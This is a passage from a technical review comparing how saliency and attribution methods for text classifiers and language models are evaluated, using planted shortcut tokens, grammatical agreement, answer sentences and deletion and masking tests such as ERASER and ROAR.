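Poerner and colleagues shuffled sentences from Yelp reviews and from newsgroup posts on 20 topics, then joined them into ten-sentence texts. If a network classified one of these texts as "electronics", a saliency method scored a hit when the word it ranked highest for that class came from an electronics post. The researchers trained five networks on each collection, including an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short phrases. The table gives the percentage of hits for two of the networks when the logit was the output being explained.

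| Method | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, L2 norm | 25 | 79 | 67 | 68 |
| Gradient × input | 59 | 89 | 81 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients (IG), signed sum | 60 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Occlusion, one word | 60 | 82 | 74 | 61 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 74 | 84 | 93 | 70 |
| Random word | 22 | 21 | 70 | 66 |

For the LSTM, the gradient norm was barely better than picking a random word on newsgroups, and slightly worse on Yelp. Occluding single words also did worse than chance for the CNN on Yelp, probably because a mixture of ten review sentences often contains redundant words of praise. Occluding seven neighbouring words at a time helped, especially for the LSTM.

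These tests assume that the decisive word comes from a document of the predicted class. This isn't always true, since a positive review can contain negative sentences and almost certainly contains neutral ones. So Poerner and colleagues advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, but they consider the comparisons between methods valid.

LIMSSE, the researchers' own version of LIME, got the best results on spliced documents. It fits its linear model to short stretches of the text, and it scored between 83 and 94 per cent when used to explain the logit.

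### Grammar as the answer key

English verbs agree with their subjects, so a network that predicts "are" in "the children with the telescope are home" should rely on "children". Poerner and colleagues trained four recurrent networks to predict from the preceding words whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They then checked whether the word each method ranked as most important was the subject, using about 1.4 million Wikipedia sentences with correct predictions.

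For the LSTM, single-word occlusion found the subject in 86 per cent of sentences, IG in 78, gradient × input in 73 and the gradient norm in 63. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have found it in 66 per cent. Seven-word occlusion found it in only 63 per cent, probably because it doesn't separate the subject's effect from that of the words around it. LIMSSE also did poorly, since its short samples often can't contain both the subject and the end of the sentence.

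Poerner and colleagues say the norm performed poorly because it discards the sign. In "few if any events in history", the LSTM correctly predicted a plural verb, but the norm of the integrated gradient picked out "history", a singular noun that probably counted against the plural.

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) extended the test to larger language models. It divided the nouns before a verb into cues, which match the verb's number, and attractors, which don't. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the cue for a plural verb is "companies", and the attractors are "U.S." and "Europe". A method passed if the noun it scored highest was a cue, or an attractor when the model predicted the wrong number. Two more datasets applied the same idea to the gender of pronouns.

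A language model's choice of verb depends on more than grammatical number. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes the verb plural, but "polling station" makes "vote" likely. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with a small one trained to predict only number or gender.

Ding and Koehn use "vanilla gradient" to mean gradient × input, and they also multiply SmoothGrad's averaged gradient by the embedding. The table shows how often each score passed for a 16-layer Transformer. Guessing would pass about half the time.

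| Score | Number, news text | Number, template sentences | Gender, long documents | Gender, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| SmoothGrad × input | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| IG | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Gradient norm | 60% | 67% | 51% | 48% |
| SmoothGrad norm | 59% | 65% | 53% | 44% |

SmoothGrad gave the best results when its scores kept their signs, but some of the worst when they were reduced to a norm. For the LSTM, SmoothGrad × input passed 78 to 98 per cent of the time, while gradient × input passed only 29 to 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

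Passing this test doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful, and Ding and Koehn call it a test of plausibility. They describe a sentence that begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A smaller Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods ranked "recovery" highest instead of the subject, "fact". The methods may all have been wrong, or the model may have reached the right answer from the wrong noun. The heatmaps pass in either case because "recovery" is also singular.

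They therefore added a consistency test, in which they swapped nouns, such as "nun" for "woman" and "son" for "boy", without changing the expected prediction. A faithful method should give similar scores to words in the same positions. On the gender templates, the correlation for SmoothGrad × input was about 0.76 for the Transformer but only 0.40 to 0.56 for the LSTM. The method had nevertheless passed the first test 98 per cent of the time on the LSTM.

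### Sentences that contain an answer

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) used question-answering data, in which the sentence containing the answer is marked. A model judged whether a passage contained the answer to a question, and the test counted a method as correct if it gave the highest score to the sentence with the answer. The test used only passages that the model had correctly judged to contain the answer.

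The researchers tested two BERT-family models, a RoBERTa classifier trained for this task and an ALBERT model that looks for the answer itself. The table shows the percentage of correct sentences on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, when they added up the token scores in each sentence.

| Method | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 75 | 91 |
| SmoothGrad | 61 | 91 |
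| IG | 67 | 86 |
| LIME | 58 | 70 |
| SHAP | 55 | 66 |
| Random sentence | 25 | 25 |

LIME and SHAP ran the model only 100 times per passage instead of the default 5,000, because more runs would have taken too long. This gave the gradient methods an advantage. SmoothGrad used only five noisy copies, while Smilkov and colleagues saw little further improvement after 50.

It is also unclear which gradient score performed so well. Rychener and colleagues describe it as a sum over the embedding dimensions. They call SmoothGrad by Captum's name for it, NoiseTunnel, which suggests that they used Captum, whose vanilla gradient takes absolute values by default. If they kept that default, the score was a kind of norm, so it was never negative. Adding up such scores over a sentence's tokens favours long sentences, which are also more likely to contain an answer. Using each sentence's highest token score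 instead lowered the vanilla gradient's result from 75 to 66 per cent for RoBERTa and from 91 to 81 per cent for ALBERT, as one would expect if length had helped.

Unlike the grammar tests, QUACKIE checks directly whether the models relied on the chosen sentence. Removing that sentence lowered the probability of "answerable" by an average of 0.62 for RoBERTa and 0.70 for ALBERT, while removing everything else lowered it by only 0.03 and 0.04. Rychener and colleagues conclude that the sentence is necessary and sufficient.

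The figures are better evidence that the answer sentence was sufficient for a positive answer than that it was necessary. RoBERTa's probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that in about 38 per cent of passages the model still classified the question as answerable without the answer sentence. In those passages something else could also trigger a positive answer, and a faithful method might rank another sentence first. Some of the errors in the table may therefore be due to the benchmark rather than the saliency methods.

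### Planting the decisive tokens

Bastings and colleagues had more control over what their models learned. Their experiments with baselines were part of a larger test of whether methods can find a shortcut, a simple rule that a model picks up from its training data and that fails on other data. They planted shortcuts as follows:

1. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data, such as #0 and #1.
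2. Sample texts from the training data, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label according to a rule, whatever the rest of the text says.
3. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20 per cent larger, and train a model on the mixture.
4. Train a second model of the same design on the original data only.
5. Give both models new texts that all contain the shortcut.

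A model trained on the mixed data has learned the rule if it gets nearly every label right, and all of these models reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy. If a model trained on the original data does no better than chance, the other words in those texts can't predict the labels, and all of these models got 50 per cent. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

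The researchers used three rules. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the "token in context" rule, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token rules, the researchers inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't rely on one token alone.

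They measured precision, the average share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top:

precision = average of (planted tokens among the top k) / k

Here k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If a method puts one of two planted tokens among its top two, its precision on that text is 0.5. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the planted tokens.

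The tests used BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on SST2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. The integrated gradients (IG) figures use the logit and 1,000 steps. The baseline was zero for the LSTM and mask tokens for BERT.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
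| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| IG | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect at finding the planted tokens on BERT, where gradient × input missed more than half of them. On the LSTM, gradient × input did much better than the norm. Bastings and colleagues recommend the norm to BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. They did not test SmoothGrad or occlusion, and each figure comes from a single trained model.

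Methods that found one planted token did not reliably find two. On the LSTM trained on IMDB, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for the single token and 0.35 for the token in context. The norm had a precision of about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. SST2 texts average only 20 tokens, but a reader would have had to go down the ranking to the 15th token on average to find both tokens of an ordered pair.

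The way the gradient was reduced to one score per token mattered as much as the saliency method. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of their norm lowered precision for BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4. The mean measures what would happen if every embedding dimension rose by the same amount, and there is no reason why that change should matter to the model. Bastings and colleagues use this result to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the entries, had found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

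Explaining the probability instead of the logit made a noticeable difference only for IG. With a mask baseline on BERT, IG's precision for the single token in toxic comments dropped from 0.70 with the logit to 0.28 with the probability.

### Why the norm worked on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm did better on BERT because the model's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, may make the gradient less noisy. They did not test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because gradient × input uses the same gradient and did much worse on BERT than on the LSTM.

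The mean ranks suggest a problem with the sign of the gradient × input scores. For BERT on SST2, the method ranked the single planted token first in 29 per cent of texts, far more often than chance, but the token's mean rank was 17. In the other 71 per cent, the token must have ranked about 23rd or 24th on average, which is close to last in texts of this length. By the same calculation, the missed tokens also ranked near the bottom on the other two datasets.

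A token that ranks either first or last probably has a large score whose sign is often wrong. The norm discards the sign, so it would rank the token first in both cases. The sign could be wrong if the planted token pushes the output just past a peak, as in the earlier example min(2a, 10 − 2a), where gradient × input gives −8 at a = 4 even though the token raised the output.

If this explanation is right, ranking tokens by the absolute value of gradient × input should also find the planted ones. AllenNLP Interpret's released code computes that score, but Bastings and colleagues did not include it in their tests. Averaging the gradient over nearby points might also correct the sign. That would fit Ding and Koehn's results, in which smoothing raised scores from worse than chance to nearly perfect. Neither prediction seems to have been tested on planted tokens.

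### Why the tests favoured different methods

The gradient norm was among the worst methods in two of the studies and the best on BERT in another. Model architecture explains part of this difference, since the norm did poorly on LSTMs in all three studies that tested them. But it also did poorly on Ding and Koehn's Transformer, so there must be another reason for its success on BERT.

| Test | Models | Strong evidence for another answer? | Gradient norm | Best of the libraries' methods |
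|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced documents | Recurrent networks, CNN | Yes | Poor, except for the CNN on newsgroups | Varies by network |
| Subject of the verb | Recurrent networks | Often | Poor | Occlusion or IG |
| Cues and attractors | LSTM, QRNN, Transformer | Always | Poor | SmoothGrad × input or IG |
| Answer sentence | RoBERTa, ALBERT | Rarely | Unclear whether tested | Vanilla gradient, level with SmoothGrad on ALBERT |
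| Planted tokens | LSTM | No | Mixed | IG |
| Planted tokens | BERT | No | Nearly perfect | Gradient norm |

The texts differ in whether they contain words that pull the model towards another answer. An attractor such as "Europe" can have a large gradient because it favours a singular verb, and the norm then ranks it above the real cue. A planted token has no such competitor, because the model has learned to ignore the other words whenever the token is present. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results even when they chose the planted token to contradict the original label, so that "#0" might appear in a positive review.

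A developer who suspects that a single strange token controls a BERT classifier can therefore start with the norm. For a review with both praise and complaints, the norm would not distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.

IG's results are harder to reconcile. It was among the better methods on recurrent networks in all three studies and passed 73 to 85 per cent of the tests on Ding and Koehn's Transformer, but it was unreliable on BERT. Differences between the tests may partly explain this. Ding and Koehn checked only whether one group of nouns outscored another, whereas Bastings and colleagues required the planted tokens to outscore every other token in the text. A method with slightly noisy scores can do well on the easier task and fail the harder one. The models and baselines also differed.

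### Planted words and ordinary language

The main objection to planted shortcuts is that they are much simpler than ordinary language. A token that appears in no normal text and always indicates the label is easier to find than a tone of irony or a "though" that joins two clauses. A method could therefore find every planted token and still wrongly explain most predictions on ordinary text.

Bastings and colleagues reply that a heatmap can only be expected to reveal shortcuts made of words. They doubt that anybody could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. Such word-based shortcuts are also a common fault in real models. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The researchers included the two-token rules because such a rating depends on several words in order. They accept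 that other shortcuts might give different results.

This is a good defence of the test when the goal is to find shortcuts, but not when it is to explain predictions in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the test for the same limited purpose, debugging text classifiers.

A follow-up suggests that real shortcuts are harder to find than planted ones. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) used the gradient norm on BERT and grouped texts by their highest-scoring words. When they planted a two-token shortcut, one group contained all 227 affected texts and no others. They then looked for ratings in 2,500 IMDB reviews that the model had classified as negative. Only half of the 245 reviews with a rating were in the group dominated by numbers, although 98 per cent of the reviews in that group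 contained a rating.

Most of the missed reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. Ebert and colleagues conclude that real patterns are subtler and determine the label less strictly. The norm may have given low scores to some ratings the model used, or the model may have based those predictions on other words, and we can't tell which without planted words that determine the label.

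In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) criticise earlier planted shortcuts as extreme cases and use actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 film reviews, inserting a "good" actor's name into some positive reviews and a "bad" actor's into some negative ones, 0.3 per cent of the total. When they swapped names in the test reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 per cent with the original names to 54 per cent with the "bad" actor's. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 per cent with the "good" actor's.

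An actor's name looks natural in a review, and these results show that the model used it. But the most important word in each review is less certain than with an artificial token. The model still classified 54 per cent of positive reviews correctly despite the "bad" actor, so other words must have outweighed the name in those reviews, and a method that always ranked the name first would sometimes be wrong. When Eshuijs and colleagues put names into 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with the opposing actor. This made the name's importance clear again but brought back the extreme case they had wanted to avoid.

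### Tests on larger models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also used spliced texts, but with generative models. They joined part of a story to a science passage and added a question about the science. One example combines a woman's return to her village with a sentence on photosynthesis, and asks in which part of the plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. They explained the first token of the answer for GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 on 2,000 such texts.

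Their score is the total credit on the relevant words in the science passage minus the total credit on the whole story. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41, depending on the model, which would mean it gave more credit to the irrelevant story than to the relevant words. HETA, the researchers' own method, scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Pramanik and colleagues say that HETA's scores are non-negative and that they scale each text's scores to add up to one. If so, no result could be higher than 1. The formula also compares a few words with an entire story, so a method that spread its credit evenly would usually score below zero. IG's result may therefore mean only that it did no better than an even spread. Two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the relevant words, and their labels may not match what the four tested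 models used.

IG's poor result agrees with what Bastings and colleagues found on BERT, but this comparison doesn't test the rest of their ranking because it leaves out vanilla gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and occlusion. No published study seems to have repeated the planted-token comparison of the norm and the signed scores on a large generative model, so the evidence for the norm still comes mainly from BERT.

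## Tests that delete or alter words

Researchers who plant a token know which word should rank first, but only in texts they have altered. Deletion tests work on ordinary texts. Researchers remove the words with the highest attribution scores, run the model again and record how far its output falls. A large fall suggests the model relied on those words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures of this kind for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Both measures use P, the model's probability for the class that it predicts on the full text:

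comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(selected words alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the selected words. It has low sufficiency, because the model stays confident when it sees nothing else. (Comprehensiveness is unrelated to completeness.)

Suppose a model gives the review "a superb and brilliant film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and a heatmap ranks "superb" first and "brilliant" second.

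| Selected words | P without them | P with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| superb, brilliant | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

With one word selected, the heatmap does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because either word of praise is enough for the model and removing one hardly changes the prediction. With two selected, it does well on both. The result therefore depends on how many words are selected. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average each measure over selections of 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens.

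DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible measures, and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### A comparison on three architectures

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, combined a deletion test with four other tests. They used film reviews averaging 835 tokens, tweets labelled by sentiment, and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. On each dataset they trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT five times from different random starts.

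They compared the vanilla gradient, gradient × input, occlusion, LIME, a sampled version of Shapley values and guided backpropagation, which lets only non-negative gradients pass backward through certain units. For each gradient method they tried two reductions, the mean over the embedding dimensions and the L2 norm. They did not test integrated gradients (IG) or SmoothGrad. The five properties they measured are listed here with results for BERT on e-SNLI:

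- **Agreement with people** is high if the words that annotators marked come near the top of the ranking. Gradient × input scored 0.62 with the norm and 0.36 with the mean, occlusion scored 0.54 and a random ranking 0.30.
- **Confidence indication** is the error made when predicting the model's confidence from the attribution scores. The Shapley method had an error of 0.071, gradient × input with the norm 0.078 and random scores 0.087.
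- **Faithfulness** is the deletion test. The researchers masked 0, 10, 20 and up to 100 per cent of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area means a faster decline.
- **Rationale consistency** checks whether two copies of a model with similar internal activations on a text also get similar heatmaps. The correlation was 0.52 for LIME and 0.31 for gradient × input with the norm.
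- **Dataset consistency** makes the same check for two texts and one model. Gradient × input with the norm had a correlation of 0.40.

A gradient method ranked first or second in every combination of model and dataset when scores were averaged over the five properties. But this average gives agreement with people the same weight as the deletion test, so a method can raise its average by being plausible. The deletion results alone are more relevant to faithfulness. Lower scores in the table are better.

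| Model and dataset | Gradient, norm | Gradient × input, mean | Gradient × input, norm | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence pairs | 38.0 | 57.0 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| BERT, film reviews | 49.1 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
| BERT, tweets | 39.3 | 55.5 | 37.0 | 52.2 |
| CNN, sentence pairs | 34.2 | 47.1 | 31.6 | 54.3 |
| CNN, film reviews | 49.0 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| CNN, tweets | 35.7 | 64.5 | 35.9 | 61.2 |
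| LSTM, sentence pairs | 38.3 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 54.7 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 36.2 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 45.0 |
| LSTM, tweets | 37.2 | 48.7 | 36.8 | 48.7 |

Ecco uses the norm of gradient × input as its score. The study supports using the norm, which beat the mean for gradient × input on every architecture and dataset. Multiplying by the input mattered much less, since the plain gradient norm was never more than 2.6 points behind and was slightly ahead in three of the nine cases. Averaged over all five properties, Ecco's score came first in only four of the nine cases (one for BERT, one for the CNN and two for the LSTM). For BERT on film reviews, it did slightly worse in the deletion test than a random ranking, which scored 49.3. The study included no models that generate text, the kind Ecco was built for.

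Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean did badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences. That can't be the reason for gradient × input, because its mean is the dot product of gradient and embedding divided by the number of dimensions, which ranks the tokens exactly as the dot product does. The plain gradient also did about as well with the mean as with the norm (both 38.0 for BERT on sentence pairs). It probably had no signs left to cancel, since the method names match Captum's and Captum's vanilla gradient takes absolute values by default. More likely, the signs of gradient × input were often wrong, as they seem to have been for planted tokens on BERT. On LSTMs, though, the signed score found planted tokens better than the norm did, and neither study explains why it did worse here.

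### Questions reduced to one word

A deletion test assumes that the model's confidence on a damaged text means something. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, gave reasons to doubt this. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the words with the lowest scores instead of the highest:

1. Score each word by gradient × input, as an estimate of how far the model's confidence would fall without it.
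2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping before the prediction changes.

To find even shorter texts, the search kept up to five candidates at each step instead of one. The tests shortened questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and the second sentence of an entailment pair, but left the paragraph, picture or first sentence intact. The models were recurrent networks from before BERT.

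The words that remain should be the important ones. On average, only 2.3 words remained in the questions about paragraphs, 2.3 in those about pictures and 1.5 in the entailment sentences. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" remained. By the measure above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than zero, the score that counts as perfect.

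People could not do the same. On 200 examples per task, crowdworkers' score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 with the reduced versions, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76 to 41 per cent. They also had little preference between the reduced texts and texts of the same length made by deleting words at random.

In another example, a paragraph names the places where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure deletes "Broncos" first, which makes it impossible to tell which team the question is about, yet the model keeps the correct answer with almost the same confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the heatmap, which correctly gave "Broncos" a low score. They argue that the model was never trained to have low confidence on texts that make no sense.

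The heatmaps were also unstable. In one question, deleting a single word that had seemed not to matter changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

To fix this, the researchers trained the models further to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when they saw a reduced text. Accuracy on normal texts stayed about the same, and the average length of the reduced questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" People's score on the reduced questions rose from 32 to 52, still far below their 81 on the full ones. Their accuracy on reduced entailment pairs whose correct label was "neutral" fell from 53 to 51 per cent. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce these gains.

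### Texts unlike anything in training

Hase and colleagues argue that when a deletion test changes a trained model's output, removing the words is undoubtedly the cause. They therefore consider the usual objection to these tests too weak. According to that objection, a drop in confidence could mean either that the model lost information it needed or that the text with gaps is so unlike its training data that the model behaves erratically.

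Their own argument is that readers expect a heatmap to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose BERT is trained to classify single words by sentiment, and occlusion then replaces each word with the mask token. The occlusion score is the model's output for the word minus its output for the mask. The mask never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. These accidents affect every score without readers knowing. The same problem applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which compare the model's output on real text with its output on altered text.

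They propose training on each text twice in the same batch, once in full and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, chosen at random, with the same label both times. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points when tokens were missing. It also hardly mattered any more how the software blanked the tokens out.

The change in training also changed the results of the deletion tests. The table shows scores for BERT on entailment pairs, in percentage points.

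| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained on gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

LIME was 24 points better than IG on sufficiency for the ordinary model, but only 6 points better for the model trained on text with gaps. Its lead shrank on both measures in all five datasets with published figures for both methods, but never disappeared. At least some of LIME's advantage on ordinary models therefore seems to come from how those models respond to unfamiliar text.

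The last two rows are search methods rather than saliency methods. Random search runs the deletion test on random sets of words and keeps the set with the best result. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and keeps altering them as long as the result improves. Every method could use up to about 1,000 passes through the model. On the ordinary model, both searches found small sets of words that left it slightly more confident than the full text did, as in the "did" example. On the model trained on gaps, the best sets left it about 14 points less confident, so the training seems to have removed much of the effect that Feng and colleagues described.

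Even with the repair, the second model may not be a fair stand-in for the first. A company that wants to explain a classifier already in use can't learn much from a differently trained one. Hase and colleagues also concede that their training may not remove all influence of the random starting weights.

### Masking words and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues had dealt with unfamiliar inputs differently, in work on images. Their method, ROAR, removes the parts that an explanation ranks as important from every image in the dataset, then trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images with gaps, the test images resemble its training data. If it is less accurate than a model trained on images with random gaps, the explanation identified useful information.

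*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* adapts ROAR to text and corrects a flaw in it. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a heatmap might correctly highlight "great". When that word is masked, a retrained model can still learn from "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the heatmap appears to be wrong. Recursive ROAR masks 10 per cent of the tokens, trains a new model, uses it to compute new scores and masks another 10 per cent, repeating this until all the tokens are masked. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked". On an artificial problem with four interchangeable clues among 16 features, the recursive version gave the correct curve and the original did not.

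Each method receives a single score. Suppose that a model's average accuracy over all the steps is 80 per cent with random masking and 74 per cent with a method's masking, and that it gets 50 per cent with everything masked. The method lowers accuracy by 6 points more than random masking does, out of a possible 30, so it scores 20 per cent. A score of zero means that the method does no better than random masking. The table gives averages over five training runs. SST consists of short sentences from film reviews, SNLI of sentence pairs, and bAbI-2 of artificial stories with questions.

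| Dataset | LSTM: gradient norm | LSTM: gradient × input | LSTM: IG | RoBERTa: gradient norm | RoBERTa: gradient × input | RoBERTa: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3 | 28 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 35 |
| SST | 8 | 28 | 38 | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| SNLI | 19 | −11 | −14 | 51 | 41 | 57 |
| bAbI-2 | 66 | 67 | 35 | 58 | 48 | 42 |

No method did best in every test. IG took about 50 times as much computation as the gradient norm, yet did worse on bAbI-2 with both models. On the two sets of film reviews, the norm did poorly with the LSTM but overtook gradient × input with RoBERTa. Bastings and colleagues found the same reversal with planted tokens. However, IG did better than the norm with RoBERTa here, although it was worse than the norm at finding planted tokens with BERT. Performance tended to drop most after the first 10 or 20 per cent of tokens were masked, so the order of the paler words in a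 heatmap probably means little.

Retraining requires a new model at every step of the curve, and the results describe a type of model rather than the specific one a developer wants to explain. It can also leak the correct label, which can make a method look worse than it is, but not better. The attribution scores in this experiment explain the correct label, so "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews and is removed from them. In the new training data, "bad" then occurs mostly in positive reviews, and the next model can use it as a sign of praise. For RoBERTa on another set of bAbI stories, performance rose slightly after 60 per cent of the tokens had been removed.

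### Training a model to expect masks

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) kept the recursive masking but dropped the retraining. Like Hase and colleagues, they trained the model on masked text in advance. They left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masked that share of its tokens at random. They used the same model to make predictions and to test explanations, so they didn't need a stand-in model.

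They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on intact texts, although training took about twice as many rounds and sometimes failed on the bAbI stories. They also checked whether masked texts were still out of distribution for the model. When every token is masked, a model should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse than that, but those trained the new way did not. A statistical test compared the models' internal activations on strategically and randomly masked texts. It found consistent agreement only after the new training, though such a test can't prove that there is no difference.

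Next they masked 10 per cent of the tokens at a time in the order given by each method, recomputing the scores after each step. The figures below use the same scale as the previous table, with zero for random masking. "Signed" means that they masked tokens with positive scores first and those with negative scores last, while "absolute" means that they ignored the sign.

| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
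|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 40 | 96 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12 | 66 |
| Gradient × input, absolute | 24 | 92 |
| IG, signed | 106 | 136 |
| IG, absolute | 45 | 98 |
| Occlusion, signed | 171 | 136 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 55 | 96 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187 | 139 |

Scores above 100 are possible because a signed method can leave only the words that count against the prediction. The model then switches to the wrong class and does worse than with no words. Absolute scores don't show which words count against the prediction, so Madsen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether comparing signed and absolute methods is fair.

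On SST2, ignoring the sign of gradient × input raised its score from worse than random to clearly better than random. For IG, keeping the sign more than doubled the score. This fits the idea that the gradient at a single point often has the wrong sign in Transformers, and that averaging along a path corrects it. Ecco's use of the norm, which discards the sign, is therefore easier to defend in practice than in theory, because the sign of gradient × input was too unreliable on these models to be worth showing.

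Madsen and colleagues could not measure how much their training improved the explanations because they consider the test invalid on ordinary models. The method also needs a model that learned to fill in masks, such as BERT or RoBERTa.

### When deletion is both method and judge

Madsen and colleagues report that occlusion methods were consistently the most faithful. "Consistently" is too strong, since signed IG equalled occlusion on bAbI-2, but occlusion did lead by a large margin on SST2. Atanasova and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite, with occlusion scoring close to a random ranking for BERT and sometimes well below it.

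Occlusion has a built-in advantage in the simplest deletion test, which removes one word. For a single word, comprehensiveness is the same subtraction as the occlusion score. If the test and occlusion also measure the same output and use the same replacement for the removed word, no method can score higher than occlusion, because occlusion has already tried every word and ranked first the one whose removal lowers the output most.

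The guarantee covers only the first word deleted. Because "superb" and "brilliant" are redundant, occlusion gives both a score near zero and may rank "film" above them. A test that computes the scores once and then removes a tenth of the text at a time, as Atanasova and colleagues did, penalizes occlusion for this ranking. A test that recomputes the scores after each step penalizes it less, because once "superb" is gone, "brilliant" gets a high score and is removed next.

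The two studies also replaced words differently. Atanasova and colleagues used zeros to compute occlusion but masks in the deletion test, and their models weren't specially trained for either. Madsen and colleagues used masks for both, on models trained to expect them. These differences probably explain much of the reversal, though neither study varied them one at a time.

Search methods have the greatest advantage because they run the deletion test themselves and keep the best result. Random search uses no gradients or other information about how the model works, yet it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of Hase and colleagues' ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues accept this advantage and recommend searching for the best explanation, as long as the model has learned to handle missing words. That is reasonable for finding the words whose removal would change the prediction most. But a high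 score on this test is no evidence that a method can divide the credit between "superb" and "brilliant", which is a different task.

### Small changes to the embeddings

Captum's two measures of explanation quality, infidelity and max-sensitivity, come from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Infidelity checks whether the scores predict how the output responds to a change in the input. For a random change I, it compares the predicted fall in the output with the actual one:

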